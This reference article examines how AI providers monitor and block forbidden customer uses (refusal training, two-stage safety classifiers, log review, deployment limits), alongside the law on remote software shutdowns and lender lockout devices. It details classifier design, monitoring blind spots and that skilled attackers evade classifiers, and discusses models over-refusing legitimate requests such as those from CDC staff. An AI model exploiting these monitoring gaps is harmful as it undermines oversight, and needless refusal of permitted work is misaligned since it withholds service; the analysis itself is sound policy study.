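# Technical Enforcement of AI Use Policies Against Powerful Customers

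## How an AI provider can see and stop what a customer does

Companies that sell access to AI models forbid certain uses, such as mass surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons. In 2026 a dispute in the United States raised the question of whether a company can enforce such limits against an army. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, had been using Anthropic's Claude models. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars a supplier from procurements for national security systems. A memorandum behind that decision warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's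 evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once it had handed it over, or read the military's requests. This lack of access also left Anthropic unable to check whether the military kept to the limits in its contract.

### Use policies and the means of enforcing them

A use policy is a provider's written list of uses that customers agree to avoid. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds individuals, businesses that build products on Claude, and customers who access Claude through a cloud company. It prohibits dozens of uses, including weapons development, predictive policing and tracking people without their consent. If Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate, it may sign contracts with government customers that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers.

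A use policy is a promise by the customer. If the customer breaks it, the provider can end the contract or sue, but only after finding out. Technical enforcement means that the provider monitors use, refuses or blocks requests, or disconnects the customer, rather than relying on contract claims alone. The methods are described below in roughly the order they apply to a request.

The first is the model's training. Developers train a model to decline some requests, and this training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so it stays with the model wherever it is used. But a model receives only text and cannot check who is asking. In *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a post for public-sector customers, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns that safety mechanisms cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need, and that police analysts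 reviewing threats and health workers processing notes on a crisis may meet refusals. Refusals also vary between models and between versions of the same model. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Providers can therefore relax a model's default refusals for customers they trust.

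A provider can also use a classifier, a second, smaller model that scores requests or answers for signs of forbidden use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its models. While Claude writes an answer, a first stage that takes very little compute calculates a running score from the model's internal activity. If the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate model fine-tuned from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and stops the answer if the result is too high. This happens before the user has the full reply, so a classifier can prevent harm as well as record it. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Skilled attackers can still evade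 classifiers. Outside testers found one serious gap in this system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

Stored logs let a provider look for patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that automated systems can detect only by comparing many requests. Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models since June 2026. Automated systems scan the stored text, and a small group of approved employees may read a conversation if, for example, those systems flag it. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Log review is limited because it happens after the answer has gone out and covers only what passed through the model. If a customer copies a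 summary into another database and uses it to pick targets, the log contains the summary but no record of the targeting.

The remaining tools are less precise. A rate limit caps how much a customer can use the model in a given time. It makes bulk misuse slower and more expensive, but it doesn't detect what the requests are for, and a ministry with a large contract will have a high cap anyway. Account suspension stops everything at once, including the lawful work the customer does through that account. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate. A provider can also withhold future versions. It can do this even when it has no access to the running system, because Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model the way a software company patches a program; it has to train and deliver a new one. A customer denied the new version keeps the old one, which loses value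 only as rival models improve.

### What classifier error rates mean at volume

Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The comparable figure for the system that Sharma and colleagues described a year earlier was 0.38%. Both figures include correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so each is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would wrongly block.

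The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a service blocks. At a rate of 0.05%, a service that handles 10 million legitimate requests a day would block 5,000 of them daily, or about 1.8 million a year. At 0.38% it would block 38,000 a day, though most users would never notice either rate.

When forbidden use is rare, as it usually is, most flags can be mistakes even if the classifier catches every forbidden request. Suppose that 100 of 10 million daily requests are forbidden, and the classifier flags 5,000 requests, including all 100. Then 4,900 of the flags, or 98%, are mistakes. A provider that suspended accounts based on flags alone would mostly suspend innocent customers, so someone has to review the flagged requests, which requires access to their text.

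Some customers also have more harmless requests blocked than an average error rate suggests. In tests by Sharma and colleagues (2025), a classifier wrongly blocked 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder set written by specialists. Their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, also found that larger classifiers made fewer such errors at the same level of protection, so the 26.05% figure probably overstates the problem for newer systems. The difference still matters for large and powerful customers, because they tend to employ specialists, whose requests look most like forbidden ones.

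### How the place of deployment decides what remains

All of these tools except trained refusals depend on where the model runs. In a provider-hosted deployment, the model runs on systems the provider operates, and every request passes through them. In a customer-controlled deployment, the model runs on systems the customer or its contractor controls, and the provider may see nothing. Several common arrangements fall between the two.

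| Deployment | What the provider can see | What it can block | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | Requests and answers as they pass, and stored logs where the terms allow | Single answers or a whole account | Access, at once |
| Third-party cloud, run by the cloud company | Little or no content; the cloud company holds the logs | Answers, through refusals and any classifier that runs with the model | Future versions; the cloud company controls current accounts |
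| Provider's service with no data kept | Each request by machine as it passes, then only scores or signals | Single answers or a whole account | Access, at once |
| Isolated or classified network under customer control | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | Only what the model has learned to refuse | Future versions |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Only what the model has learned to refuse, until someone retrains it | Future versions |

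When customers use a model through a third-party cloud, the cloud provider often polices their use in place of the model's developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on its Bedrock service for up to 30 days, its staff may review what classifiers flag, and it does not share the stored text with the developer. Amazon may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or fails to answer questions about its use. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models it sells. OpenAI cannot see the prompts, and authorised Microsoft employees can read flagged ones. Customers that Microsoft manages through an account team, or that belong to an eligible programme, may apply for modified monitoring, which ends the storage and human review but may leave automated checks running.

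Two customers using Claude on the same cloud may be monitored by different companies. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists two versions of Claude on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and the company that manages each version processes its data. A customer that wants Anthropic to see less can choose the version that Google manages.

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after it has returned the reply. The provider can still run real-time classifiers, and Anthropic keeps their results to enforce its policy, but the provider can no longer compare requests with one another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for such customers judge each interaction separately.

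In 2026 AI providers and their customers bargained openly over data retention. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it required all users to accept 30 days of retention, including businesses with zero-retention contracts. Many customers in regulated industries objected. On 19 August OpenAI previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' terms. On 1 September, twelve weeks after its rule took effect, Anthropic announced an alternative. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design developed with more than 100 organisations, including a body representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated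 systems still scan the data, but the flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. In the meantime, eligible customers received zero retention on the new models.

The banks had ordinary reasons for objecting, such as duties of confidentiality, and nothing suggests that they wanted to break the use policy. The design also suits the threats Anthropic lists for it, which include stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, because the customer's management is usually a victim in those cases and wants the warning. It works badly where management has ordered the forbidden use, since the warning then goes to the people responsible. OpenAI's version gives the provider somewhat more information: the category and severity of an alert, though not the text. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act. Its general terms also reserve the right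 to end zero retention for a particular customer, on written notice, where OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

On an isolated or classified network, the provider may not be able to see even the alerts. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring system could not intervene. Not all classified deployments limit the provider in this way. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would serve the Department of War only through the cloud and would run its own "safety stack", its name for the refusals, classifiers and monitoring around a model.

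A provider is least able to see or stop what customers do once they have downloaded a model's weights. Anyone who holds a copy can run it offline, and a skilled team can retrain it to refuse less. Amazon's documentation reflects this difference. Amazon stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's models on Bedrock for 30 days, except traffic from gpt-oss, the family whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

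### One request from three senders

Even with full access to the text, a provider may not be able to tell whether a use is forbidden. Suppose someone uploads a month of location records for one named person and asks Claude to summarise where that person went. A journalist, a police force and an intelligence agency could each send the same request and file.

Anthropic's policy bars tracking a person's movements without consent, including by analysing records collected earlier. Journalism is exempt unless the journalist uses the result for one of the banned purposes. The policy forbids the police force's request, because it lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as an example of prohibited use. The intelligence agency's position depends on its contract. Anthropic has written exceptions for selected government agencies that permit legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis,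 so the summary may be allowed if the person is a foreign target. The version of the policy that applied to the Department of War still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. Ten thousand summaries about Americans may well be mass surveillance, though one hardly is, and the provider cannot tell from a single summary whether it is part of a larger set.

Most of the facts that determine whether a request breaks the policy are outside the text of the request. The provider knows which account sent it and what contract covers it, and any logs the provider keeps show how many similar requests came before. For other facts, such as whether the person concerned consented or whether a warrant exists, it has to take the customer's word, and a user can also lie about being a journalist.

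This limits what a better classifier could achieve. If 90 of 100 identical requests come from journalists and 10 from police forces, a classifier that reads only the text must treat all 100 alike, however well it is trained. It either blocks 90 permitted uses or misses 10 forbidden ones. Instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to classify because they are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so the text alone is enough to label them. The error rates of 0.05% and 0.38% come from that easier kind of problem and are weak evidence of how well a provider could detect surveillance.

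### Powerful customers and five conditions for enforcement

When a small business breaks a provider's policy, the provider can close its account, and that usually ends the matter. A powerful customer is one that can retaliate, switch supplier, hire experts to get round a block, or change the rules that bind the provider. Size alone does not make a customer powerful. One farmer has little power over a tractor manufacturer, but a farmers' movement can gain a good deal by winning a new repair law. Governments often have all four abilities, and they can change the rules by legislating.

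The cases in this reference come from several industries, and in many of them the supplier had a working switch and still failed to enforce its limit. To compare them, this reference uses a framework of its own, with five conditions that must all hold:

1. The provider must see the use. Encryption, a third-party cloud or an isolated network can each prevent this.
2. The provider must recognise the use as forbidden. As with the location records, this may take knowledge of the customer's identity, purpose and legal authority.
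3. The provider must be able to stop the use. Blocking one answer, closing an account and withholding next year's model are very different powers, and a provider may have only the last.
4. The provider must be legally entitled to stop it. A contract can grant this right or remove it, for instance through an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use the product for every lawful purpose whatever the supplier's policy says. Courts and statutes can also forbid a supplier to disable a product without first going to a judge.
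5. The provider must withstand the customer's response. That response may be a lawsuit, a lost contract, a technical workaround or an official sanction.

The third and fifth conditions are in tension. A customer that depends on a product has good reason to fear a supplier who can turn it off, and the Department of War treated that supposed ability as grounds for exclusion in its memorandum. A provider that actually keeps this ability can enforce more, but its most powerful customers then have a reason to demand that it give the ability up, or to buy from a provider without it.

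## Software vendors that remotely disabled business customers, and the law that followed

Suppliers of business software could disable their customers' systems remotely long before anyone sold access to AI models, and a few did so during contract disputes. American lawyers call it electronic self-help when a supplier does this to enforce a contract without first going to court. The lawsuits and model laws that followed bear mainly on the fourth condition, whether a supplier has a legal right to stop the customer. The best-documented disputes began with an unpaid bill, which is easier to prove than a forbidden use.

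### Logisticon and Revlon

In 1989 Revlon, the largest American maker of mass-market cosmetics, hired Logisticon, a firm in Santa Clara, California, to write inventory software for warehouses in Phoenix and Edison, New Jersey. The contract was worth $1.2 million. Revlon had annual sales of $3 billion and Logisticon less than $20 million, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990). Revlon complained that the software never worked properly. On 9 October 1990 it told Logisticon it wanted to cancel and would pay nothing more until Logisticon had fixed the faults. The Los Angeles Times put the unpaid balance at $180,000.

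Revlon had given Logisticon dial-up access to its computers to develop and test the programs. In the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon used that access to disable the programs without warning. A few hours later Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, faxed Revlon an offer to restore the software within hours once the companies agreed on the outstanding payments. He described the shutdown as "the only leverage available".

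Both warehouses stopped for three days, and hundreds of workers went home. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* relayed Revlon's claim that it had been unable to ship as much as $60 million in goods, while Gitter's *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (1993) put the delivery delays at $20 million. Even the lower figure is more than 100 times the unpaid balance, but both figures measure the value of delayed goods rather than lost profits. A Revlon spokesman said that shops would not run short, and the company had two other distribution centres.

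Logisticon restored the software on 19 October, under what Gallagher called "some pressure". Revlon sued three days later, calling the fax extortionate in its complaint. The companies had settled on undisclosed terms by early January 1991, so no court decided whether the shutdown was lawful. Logisticon easily met the first three conditions, since it knew that Revlon had not paid and it could stop all use at once. But its legal right was doubtful, and it gave in after only three days to a customer more than 150 times its size.

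### What the courts looked at

A federal court in Minnesota ruled on a remote shutdown in 1991, in *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* According to Quimbee's account of the case, two farm-equipment dealers had leased computers from a leasing firm and licensed software from its affiliate, Automatic Data Processing. The dealers stopped paying, and the supplier deactivated the software. The dealers argued that this went beyond the access they had authorised. According to Gitter, the court rejected the argument because the contract authorised the access and the dealers' default had triggered its cancellation clause. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 1992.

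*Software Contracting* (O'Rourke, 2007) presents draft principles for the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that proposes improvements to the law. The draft includes an example of hidden code based on *Franks & Sons v. Information Solutions*, a 1988 federal case from Oklahoma. A supplier secretly puts a "drop-dead" device into software for a transport company. Once triggered, the device would make the company lose track of about 90 trucks across the United States and Canada and leave it unable to work out its drivers' pay. Under the draft, the supplier acts wrongfully because it did not disclose the device conspicuously in the contract.

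Another of O'Rourke's examples draws on *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems*, a 1991 decision of the Missouri Court of Appeals, and *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg*, a 1996 case in a federal court in California. In this example, the contract doesn't mention disabling the software. The companies disagree about whether the software works as promised, and the supplier sends an employee who pretends to fix bugs but installs a "time bomb", code that stops the program a week later. The 2007 draft covered only remote acts, so it did not apply to this example, but it noted that the customer might sue in tort or for bad faith. The outcomes in both examples follow from the draft's proposed rules, not from what the courts decided.

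The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) is a model law on software contracts. The UCITA Standby Committee's *Agenda* (2001) reviewed the case law and found few decisions, which generally allowed a supplier to disable software if the contract provided for it or some other law permitted it. On that reading, the farm dealers lost because they had agreed to give the supplier this power and then failed to pay. A supplier that hides the disabling code, or gets into the customer's system under a pretext, cannot claim such an agreement.

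The other laws that might permit disabling come from secured lending and leasing. A lender with a security interest in goods, meaning a right to take them if the borrower defaults, can disable them where they are without going to court or giving notice. The lender must avoid a "breach of the peace", which essentially means violence or the threat of it. Lenders later used the same power to lock cars. Courts have tolerated a good deal of deception by creditors. Gitter cites a nineteenth-century case in which a court upheld a repossession by creditors who got into a home by posing as piano tuners. Because a supplier can disable software by telephone, without meeting anyone, Gitter concluded that customers would struggle to show a breach of the peace.

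### Sections 815 and 816 of UCITA

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) set out a procedure for remote shutdowns. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a private organisation that drafts laws for states to enact, approved the act in July 1999. Section 815 let a supplier that had cancelled a licence take back its copies and prevent further use. The supplier could do this without going to court only if it followed section 816 and avoided any breach of the peace and any foreseeable risk of personal injury or significant damage to other property or data.

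Section 816 required the customer to agree specifically to the term allowing remote disabling; accepting the licence as a whole was not enough. The term had to name the person who would receive any warning and provide a simple way to change that person. In the summer of 2000 the commissioners added a ban on electronic self-help in mass-market transactions. This protected consumers, but according to *Protecting Your Corporate Client Against the Pitfalls of UCITA* (McDonald, 2000), the definition of a mass-market transaction would almost always exclude medium-sized and large businesses.

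The supplier then had to send the customer a notice that described the alleged breach and gave a contact to discuss it with. It had to wait at least 15 days after the customer received the notice before disabling the software. In the meantime the customer could ask a court for an injunction, and the court had to consider the request promptly. The court could forbid the shutdown even if the licence allowed it, after weighing irreparable harm to either side, the likely outcome of the case and the danger to other people.

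Whatever the customer had signed, a supplier could not lawfully disable software if it had reason to know that this would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affected people outside the dispute. McDonald, a lawyer for a company that bought software, advised customers who could not avoid a self-help clause to have the supplier acknowledge in the contract that a shutdown would cause such harm. She argued that this should effectively cancel the clause. A hospital or an army could claim such harm far more easily than a cosmetics company could.

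A customer could recover direct and incidental damages for a wrongful shutdown. It could also recover consequential damages, which cover knock-on losses such as missed sales, in three situations, even if the licence excluded them: the customer had warned the supplier within the 15 days about the nature and size of its likely losses, the supplier had reason to know of the danger to the public, or the supplier had not given the required notice. The third would have applied to a supplier that behaved as Logisticon did.

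UCITA was more lenient towards controls that blocked only a forbidden use. Section 605 let a supplier build in an "automatic restraint" to prevent use that was inconsistent with the agreement, such as a lock that stops a 51st person from logging in to software licensed for 50. The supplier did not have to give notice and was not liable for losses that the restraint caused, but it could not block the customer from reaching its own data by other means. McDonald accepted that most customers would have little problem with a limit on users. She worried that a supplier could stretch the section, for example by deciding that a licence did not cover one of the customer's affiliates and cutting that affiliate off without notice. By November 2001 the text barred suppliers from using section 605 to enforce remedies for breach and made deliberate shutdowns subject to section 816. A classifier that blocks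 a single forbidden request is closer to the lock on the 51st user than to Logisticon's remote shutdown.

### Objections and the ban of 2002

Supporters presented section 816 as a restriction on suppliers. A law professor told the Federal Trade Commission in *UCITA* (Nimmer 2000) that UCITA protected business customers more than existing law did, because it allowed no self-help without specific agreement. Carlyle Ring, who chaired the drafting committee, thought that suppliers could use the remedy effectively only in the most serious cases, such as a customer's improper disclosure of confidential information. Two British lawyers reported his view in SCL's *UCITA* (2001) but doubted that it settled the matter, because the threat of a shutdown alone might often get a supplier what it wanted.

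McDonald expected the act to make shutdowns more common. She thought suppliers had rarely used them because the law was unclear and they feared liability, and UCITA gave them a procedure they could follow safely. She also found the safeguards weak. A supplier could give notice by email, which took effect on arrival even if nobody read it. Fifteen days was a short time to brief a lawyer, file papers and obtain a ruling. According to the official commentary, correcting the breach would end the supplier's right to disable the software, but the act contained no such rule. Customers' representatives had repeatedly asked for one, and the drafters had declined.

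Cem Kaner, a software engineer and lawyer, saw the shutdown function itself as the main danger. Kaner (1999), in *Closing Notes on UCITA*, compared it to a refrigerator sold on condition that the buyer leave the kitchen door unlocked in case the seller wants the refrigerator back, which would also let in burglars. A bug could trigger the function by accident, and a former employee of the supplier could use it for extortion. A contract that forbade self-help would not remove the risk, because the code might still be in the program. Kaner and Sharon Roberts, who represented a group of independent computer consultants, proposed banning self-help and letting suppliers recover their legal fees when they went to court to stop a customer. This answered the argument that small firms needed self-help because they could not afford lawsuits. According to Kaner, the drafting committee never took the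 idea seriously.

The opposition eventually succeeded. Kaner counted the attorneys general of 25 states among the act's opponents. In November 2001 the UCITA Standby Committee considered several proposals to forbid electronic self-help or require a court's permission for it, and the 2002 version of the act prohibited it. By then the model act had little influence. Only Virginia and Maryland ever enacted it, both by September 2000, and the later ban did not automatically amend their statutes. *What's Software Got To Do with It?* describes the "bomb shelter" laws that several other states passed to stop contracts from bringing in UCITA by choosing the law of a state that had adopted it. Elsewhere, courts continued to rely on general contract law, the commercial code and the handful of earlier cases.

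### The American Law Institute's court-order rule

The American Law Institute approved its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* in May 2009. These recommendations become law only where a court adopts them. The two drafters explained the rule on disabling software in an article of the same title in *Communications of the ACM*. A supplier may not use automated disablement as a remedy for breach against consumers, or for generally available software sold on standard terms. In other contracts, the term allowing disablement must be conspicuous, and the supplier must give notice and a chance to correct the breach, then obtain a court order before disabling anything. The customer cannot waive these protections, and the contract cannot limit damages for violating them. The approved rule also covers time bombs, which the 2007 draft had left out.

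O'Rourke's draft required a supplier to get a court order before shutting down a customer's software, so the shutdown would no longer be self-help. The draft gave two main reasons for this requirement. First, whether a customer has committed a serious breach depends heavily on the circumstances, so a judge should consider that question before the shutdown. Second, damages awarded afterwards may not repair a business that a shutdown has crippled. The judge could require the supplier to post a bond, or refuse permission if the shutdown would probably cause substantial injury to people outside the dispute.

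The draft also recognised a reason other than unpaid bills for disabling software. O'Rourke noted that the remedy may be particularly important when a customer's use of a product could seriously harm people or property, or when the customer is in a country that will not enforce an American injunction. This is close to an AI provider's reason for wanting to stop a forbidden use. The draft still required the software provider to go to court first, which takes time and requires evidence of what the customer is doing.

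Suppliers that sold to large, well-informed businesses objected that the rules interfered with freedom of contract. The drafters replied in Communications of the ACM that many business users are small firms that cannot afford lawyers to negotiate complicated terms, and that protecting every firm is better than trying to separate the knowledgeable ones from the rest. As a result, a company the size of Revlon gets the same protection as a dentist's office, even though the larger company has lawyers and technical staff who can respond to a threat.

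### What a wrongly disabled customer can claim

The customer's simplest claim is for breach of contract, because the supplier promised the use of the software and then took it away, but the damages may be small. Suppliers' contracts typically exclude consequential damages and cap direct damages at the licence fee, according to McDonald, and most of the harm from a shutdown is consequential. Suppose Revlon had lost $2 million in profit, a tenth of the lower estimate of its delayed deliveries. An exclusion of consequential damages could have left it with nothing for those profits. Even without that exclusion, a cap at the contract price of $1.2 million would have left $800,000 uncovered. McDonald pointed out that a supplier that risks only its fee has little reason not to disable the software. She also warned that many software companies had few assets, so a customer might win a large judgment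 and collect little of it.

Customers may also have claims in tort. One is conversion, which means wrongly taking or controlling someone else's property. This claim is harder to make if the supplier still owns the software, but stronger if the shutdown also locks up or destroys the customer's own data. Logisticon denied destroying any of Revlon's data. A customer might also claim interference with its contracts if a supplier deliberately stops it from serving its own clients. Unlike a simple contract claim, this requires the customer to prove what the supplier knew or intended.

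Computer misuse law could expose a supplier to criminal as well as civil liability. In 1993 Gitter argued that a vendor allowed into a system only to develop and test software exceeds its authorisation when it uses that access to repossess the software. The federal statute then in force defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person was not entitled to obtain or alter. The fraud provision that Gitter discussed also required an intent to defraud. The farm dealers' similar argument failed because their contract authorised the access. In Britain, the Federation Against Software Theft suggested that self-help might break the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Lawyers writing for SCL doubted this where the customer had specifically agreed to the remedy. In both countries, whether a shutdown was lawful or possibly criminal could depend on the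 wording of the contract.

### How far this law reaches hosted AI

When an AI provider stops answering a customer's requests, it changes nothing on the customer's computers. The American Law Institute's principles do not require a court order in such cases. Their drafters explained in a footnote in Communications of the ACM that a provider has not carried out an automated disablement when it fails to give a customer access to software on the provider's own system. Kaner's main objection does not apply either, because a provider needs no back door into the customer's machines to close an account. The objections about leverage and harm to outsiders remain. A customer that has built its work around a hosted model may be as unable to operate without it as Revlon's warehouses were without their software.

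A provider still needs a legal basis for cutting a customer off. O'Rourke's 2007 draft contained a separate rule on cancelling contracts, including those for access to software on a remote system. Under the draft, a provider may cancel only if the customer has committed a material (serious) breach and failed to correct it. The provider must give reasonable notice, unless notice would itself cause or threaten material harm or loss to the provider. A wrongful cancellation has no legal effect, and the customer keeps its rights. A customer with its own copy of the software could then keep using it, but a customer using a hosted model has no copy and must persuade a court to order the service restored, as an Indian oil refiner tried to do after Microsoft suspended its cloud services in 2025.

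A material breach is harder to prove for a forbidden use than for an unpaid bill. Logisticon could use its accounts to show that it had not been paid, but an AI provider's logs of location summaries would not show whether the people concerned had consented. If the provider cancelled a police force's contract over those summaries and the police then proved consent, the provider would itself have broken the contract. It can avoid this problem by writing into its terms a broader right of suspension that does not require proof of a material breach.

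Anthropic has graded measures, so it can respond to a suspicion with something milder than cutting the customer off. Amazon has the right to suspend a Bedrock customer that doesn't answer its questions. This helps when Amazon can see that something looks wrong but cannot establish the customer's purpose, though it doesn't help if the customer gives a false answer. Neither company makes suspension depend on a court order.

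Liability clauses affect how willing a provider will be to use such rights. If an AI contract contains the exclusion and cap that McDonald considered typical of software agreements, the provider can suspend a customer on suspicion without risking much more than its fees. A customer suspended by mistake would then bear most of the resulting loss.

The stricter rules on disabling would matter more for a model running on the customer's own computers, if the provider had a way to reach it. Anthropic had no way to reach its model on the US military's systems. Declining to supply the next version is not disablement, since the old version keeps working. A provider could also agree in advance with the customer that a delivered model will stop at the end of a fixed period unless both sides renew. O'Rourke's draft did not restrict such arrangements, including those in which the customer has to get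 a new key to continue. Section 605 of UCITA likewise allowed a restraint that took effect when a contract's stated term ended. An expiry date gives the provider a regular chance to end the customer's use, but a forbidden use that begins the day after renewal could continue until the next expiry date.

A customer with enough bargaining power can refuse all of this. In 2000, McDonald drafted clauses for buyers that AI customers could adopt with little change. Under these clauses, the supplier promises not to interfere electronically with the customer's use during a dispute without a court order. It also guarantees that the software contains no undisclosed time-out or other code that could restrict use, and accepts unlimited liability if it breaks either promise. McDonald suggested that if a supplier objected that it could not afford to go to court, the customer could offer to pay the supplier's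 legal fees whenever the supplier won.

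## Lockout devices on cars and solar panels bought on credit

Lenders have used remote disabling on a much larger scale than software vendors. They install a device that lets them shut off a car or solar panel when the borrower misses a payment. These borrowers are usually poor and have little power over the lender. A randomised experiment by economists makes it possible to measure how much the threat of a shutdown changes what customers do.

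### The experiment in Uganda

Fenix International sells small solar systems in Uganda. The most popular produces 10 watts, enough for lamps, a radio and phone charging. Customers pay in small instalments by mobile phone, and if a payment is late, the battery stops supplying electricity until the customer pays again. Fenix also lends money for school fees to customers who have paid off their system, using the system as security. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, used these loans to test whether the lockout makes people repay.

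In May 2019 text messages went out to 27,081 eligible customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested. The economists divided them at random into four groups. Fenix offered the first group a loan that it would enforce by locking the solar system, and the second group the same loan without the lock. The third group received the same offer as the first, but those who accepted then learned that Fenix would not use the lock. The fourth group received no offer. Each loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings (about $81, or 6% of a household's annual income), with a deposit of 50,000 shillings and 100 daily payments of 3,000. Fenix made 1,031 loans.

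After 200 days, 66% of borrowers with the lock had repaid in full, compared with 47% of those without it. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024) estimated in the Quarterly Journal of Economics that the lock raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points. In the working paper version, even the loans with the lock lost money on average. Fenix had relaxed its usual criteria and offered larger loans for the experiment.

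A lock can raise repayment because borrowers who have the money decide to pay, or because people who expect to default turn the loan down. Borrowers in the third group accepted the loan expecting a lock, as those in the first group did, but faced no lock when their payments fell due. The difference in repayment between the first and third groups therefore measures the lock's effect on borrowers' behaviour, and the difference between the third and second groups measures its effect on who takes the loan. At 150 days, borrowers had repaid 70% of the principal with the lock and 57% without it. Changed behaviour accounted for 9 of those 13 percentage points, and for about two-thirds of the effect across the different measures.

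The estimate for selection is less certain. Fewer people took the loan when it came with the lock (44%, against 51% without), but the effect of selection on repayment was not statistically significant by itself. Some people in the third group also learned before paying the deposit that there would be no lock. When Gertler and colleagues counted only borrowers who had paid before learning this, changed behaviour still explained most of the lock's effect on repayment. All borrowers received the same text reminders, so the lock probably did more than remind people to pay.

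In the economists' model, a lock works only on borrowers who have the money to pay and would lose at least as much value from the lock as the payment due. The second condition is *λv* ≥ *p*, where *v* is the value of the electricity to the household, *λ* is the share of that value the lock takes away, and *p* is the payment. Suppose a household has the money, the electricity is worth 4,000 shillings to it, and the payment is 3,000. It would pay to avoid a complete lock (*λ* = 1), which would take away the full 4,000, but not to avoid a lock that took away only half the value, or 2,000.

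A household with no income cannot pay with or without a lock, so the lock only leaves it without light. In the model, a more effective lock can therefore leave households worse off overall even as it reduces deliberate default. The median borrower with a secured loan spent 50 of the first 200 days locked out. But the lender had little reason to offer the loans without a lock, and in a typical household with three school-age children, an offer of credit raised the share enrolled in school from 88% to 91%.

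### Starter-interrupt devices in American cars

In the United States, lenders fit similar locks to cars bought by "subprime" borrowers, who have poor credit records. A starter-interrupt device lets the lender prevent the engine from starting by sending a command, and some devices also report the car's location. *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah, 2016) describes a common version that flashes and beeps as the due date approaches. After each payment, the lender gives the borrower a code that keeps the car working for another payment period. Borrowers who miss a payment can usually get an emergency code that restarts the car for 24 hours, though some complained that the codes failed or that they could have only one a month. By 2014, about 2 million vehicles had the devices, according to New York Times reporting that CBS News summarised.

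Lockout devices left some borrowers stranded. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018) describes Erin Hayes, a North Carolina driver who forgot a payment in 2013. When she got into her car at work, it would only beep. The lender had installed the device without her knowledge. Atta-Krah also cites a lender that disabled the car of a woman who needed to take her asthmatic ten-year-old to an emergency room.

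Borrowers and the industry disagree about whether the devices can stop a moving car. Weil's *Auto Controllers* recounts how T. Candice Smith's steering froze and her engine cut out in the express lane of a Las Vegas freeway in 2012. Manufacturers and lenders say that this is impossible and that the devices act only on the starter. Individual accounts cannot settle the question, but a device that only blocks the starter can still endanger people. In *Starter Cut-off Devices Keep Car Payments Coming But Scare Consumers*, a 2013 St. Louis Post-Dispatch report reposted by the Consumers Council of Missouri, a lawyer described a client whose car stalled in an intersection with a child aboard. The device blocked the restart, and she had to roll the car to the side of the road.

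The industry argues that the devices reduce losses, which lets lenders offer larger loans and better cars. The Ugandan results support the claim about losses. Atta-Krah objected that lenders were relying on the device instead of checking whether borrowers could afford the loan, and that this led to more defaults. Both claims can be true, because a lock may improve repayment on each loan while encouraging the lender to make worse ones. Fenix's experimental loans, some of which went to riskier customers than it normally accepted, lost money despite the lock.

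### Mistaken shutdowns and a borrowed password

USASF Servicing, a company in Georgia, collected payments on car loans from a chain of dealers in the south-eastern United States. Its policy was to sound warning tones for four days after a missed payment and disable the car once the borrower was five days late, unless the borrower had promised to pay. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2024), USASF wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times from 2016 onwards and sounded more than 71,000 false warnings. The company blamed programming errors, communication failures between systems, and human error. In at least 1,500 cases, it had explicitly promised the borrower to leave the car alone.

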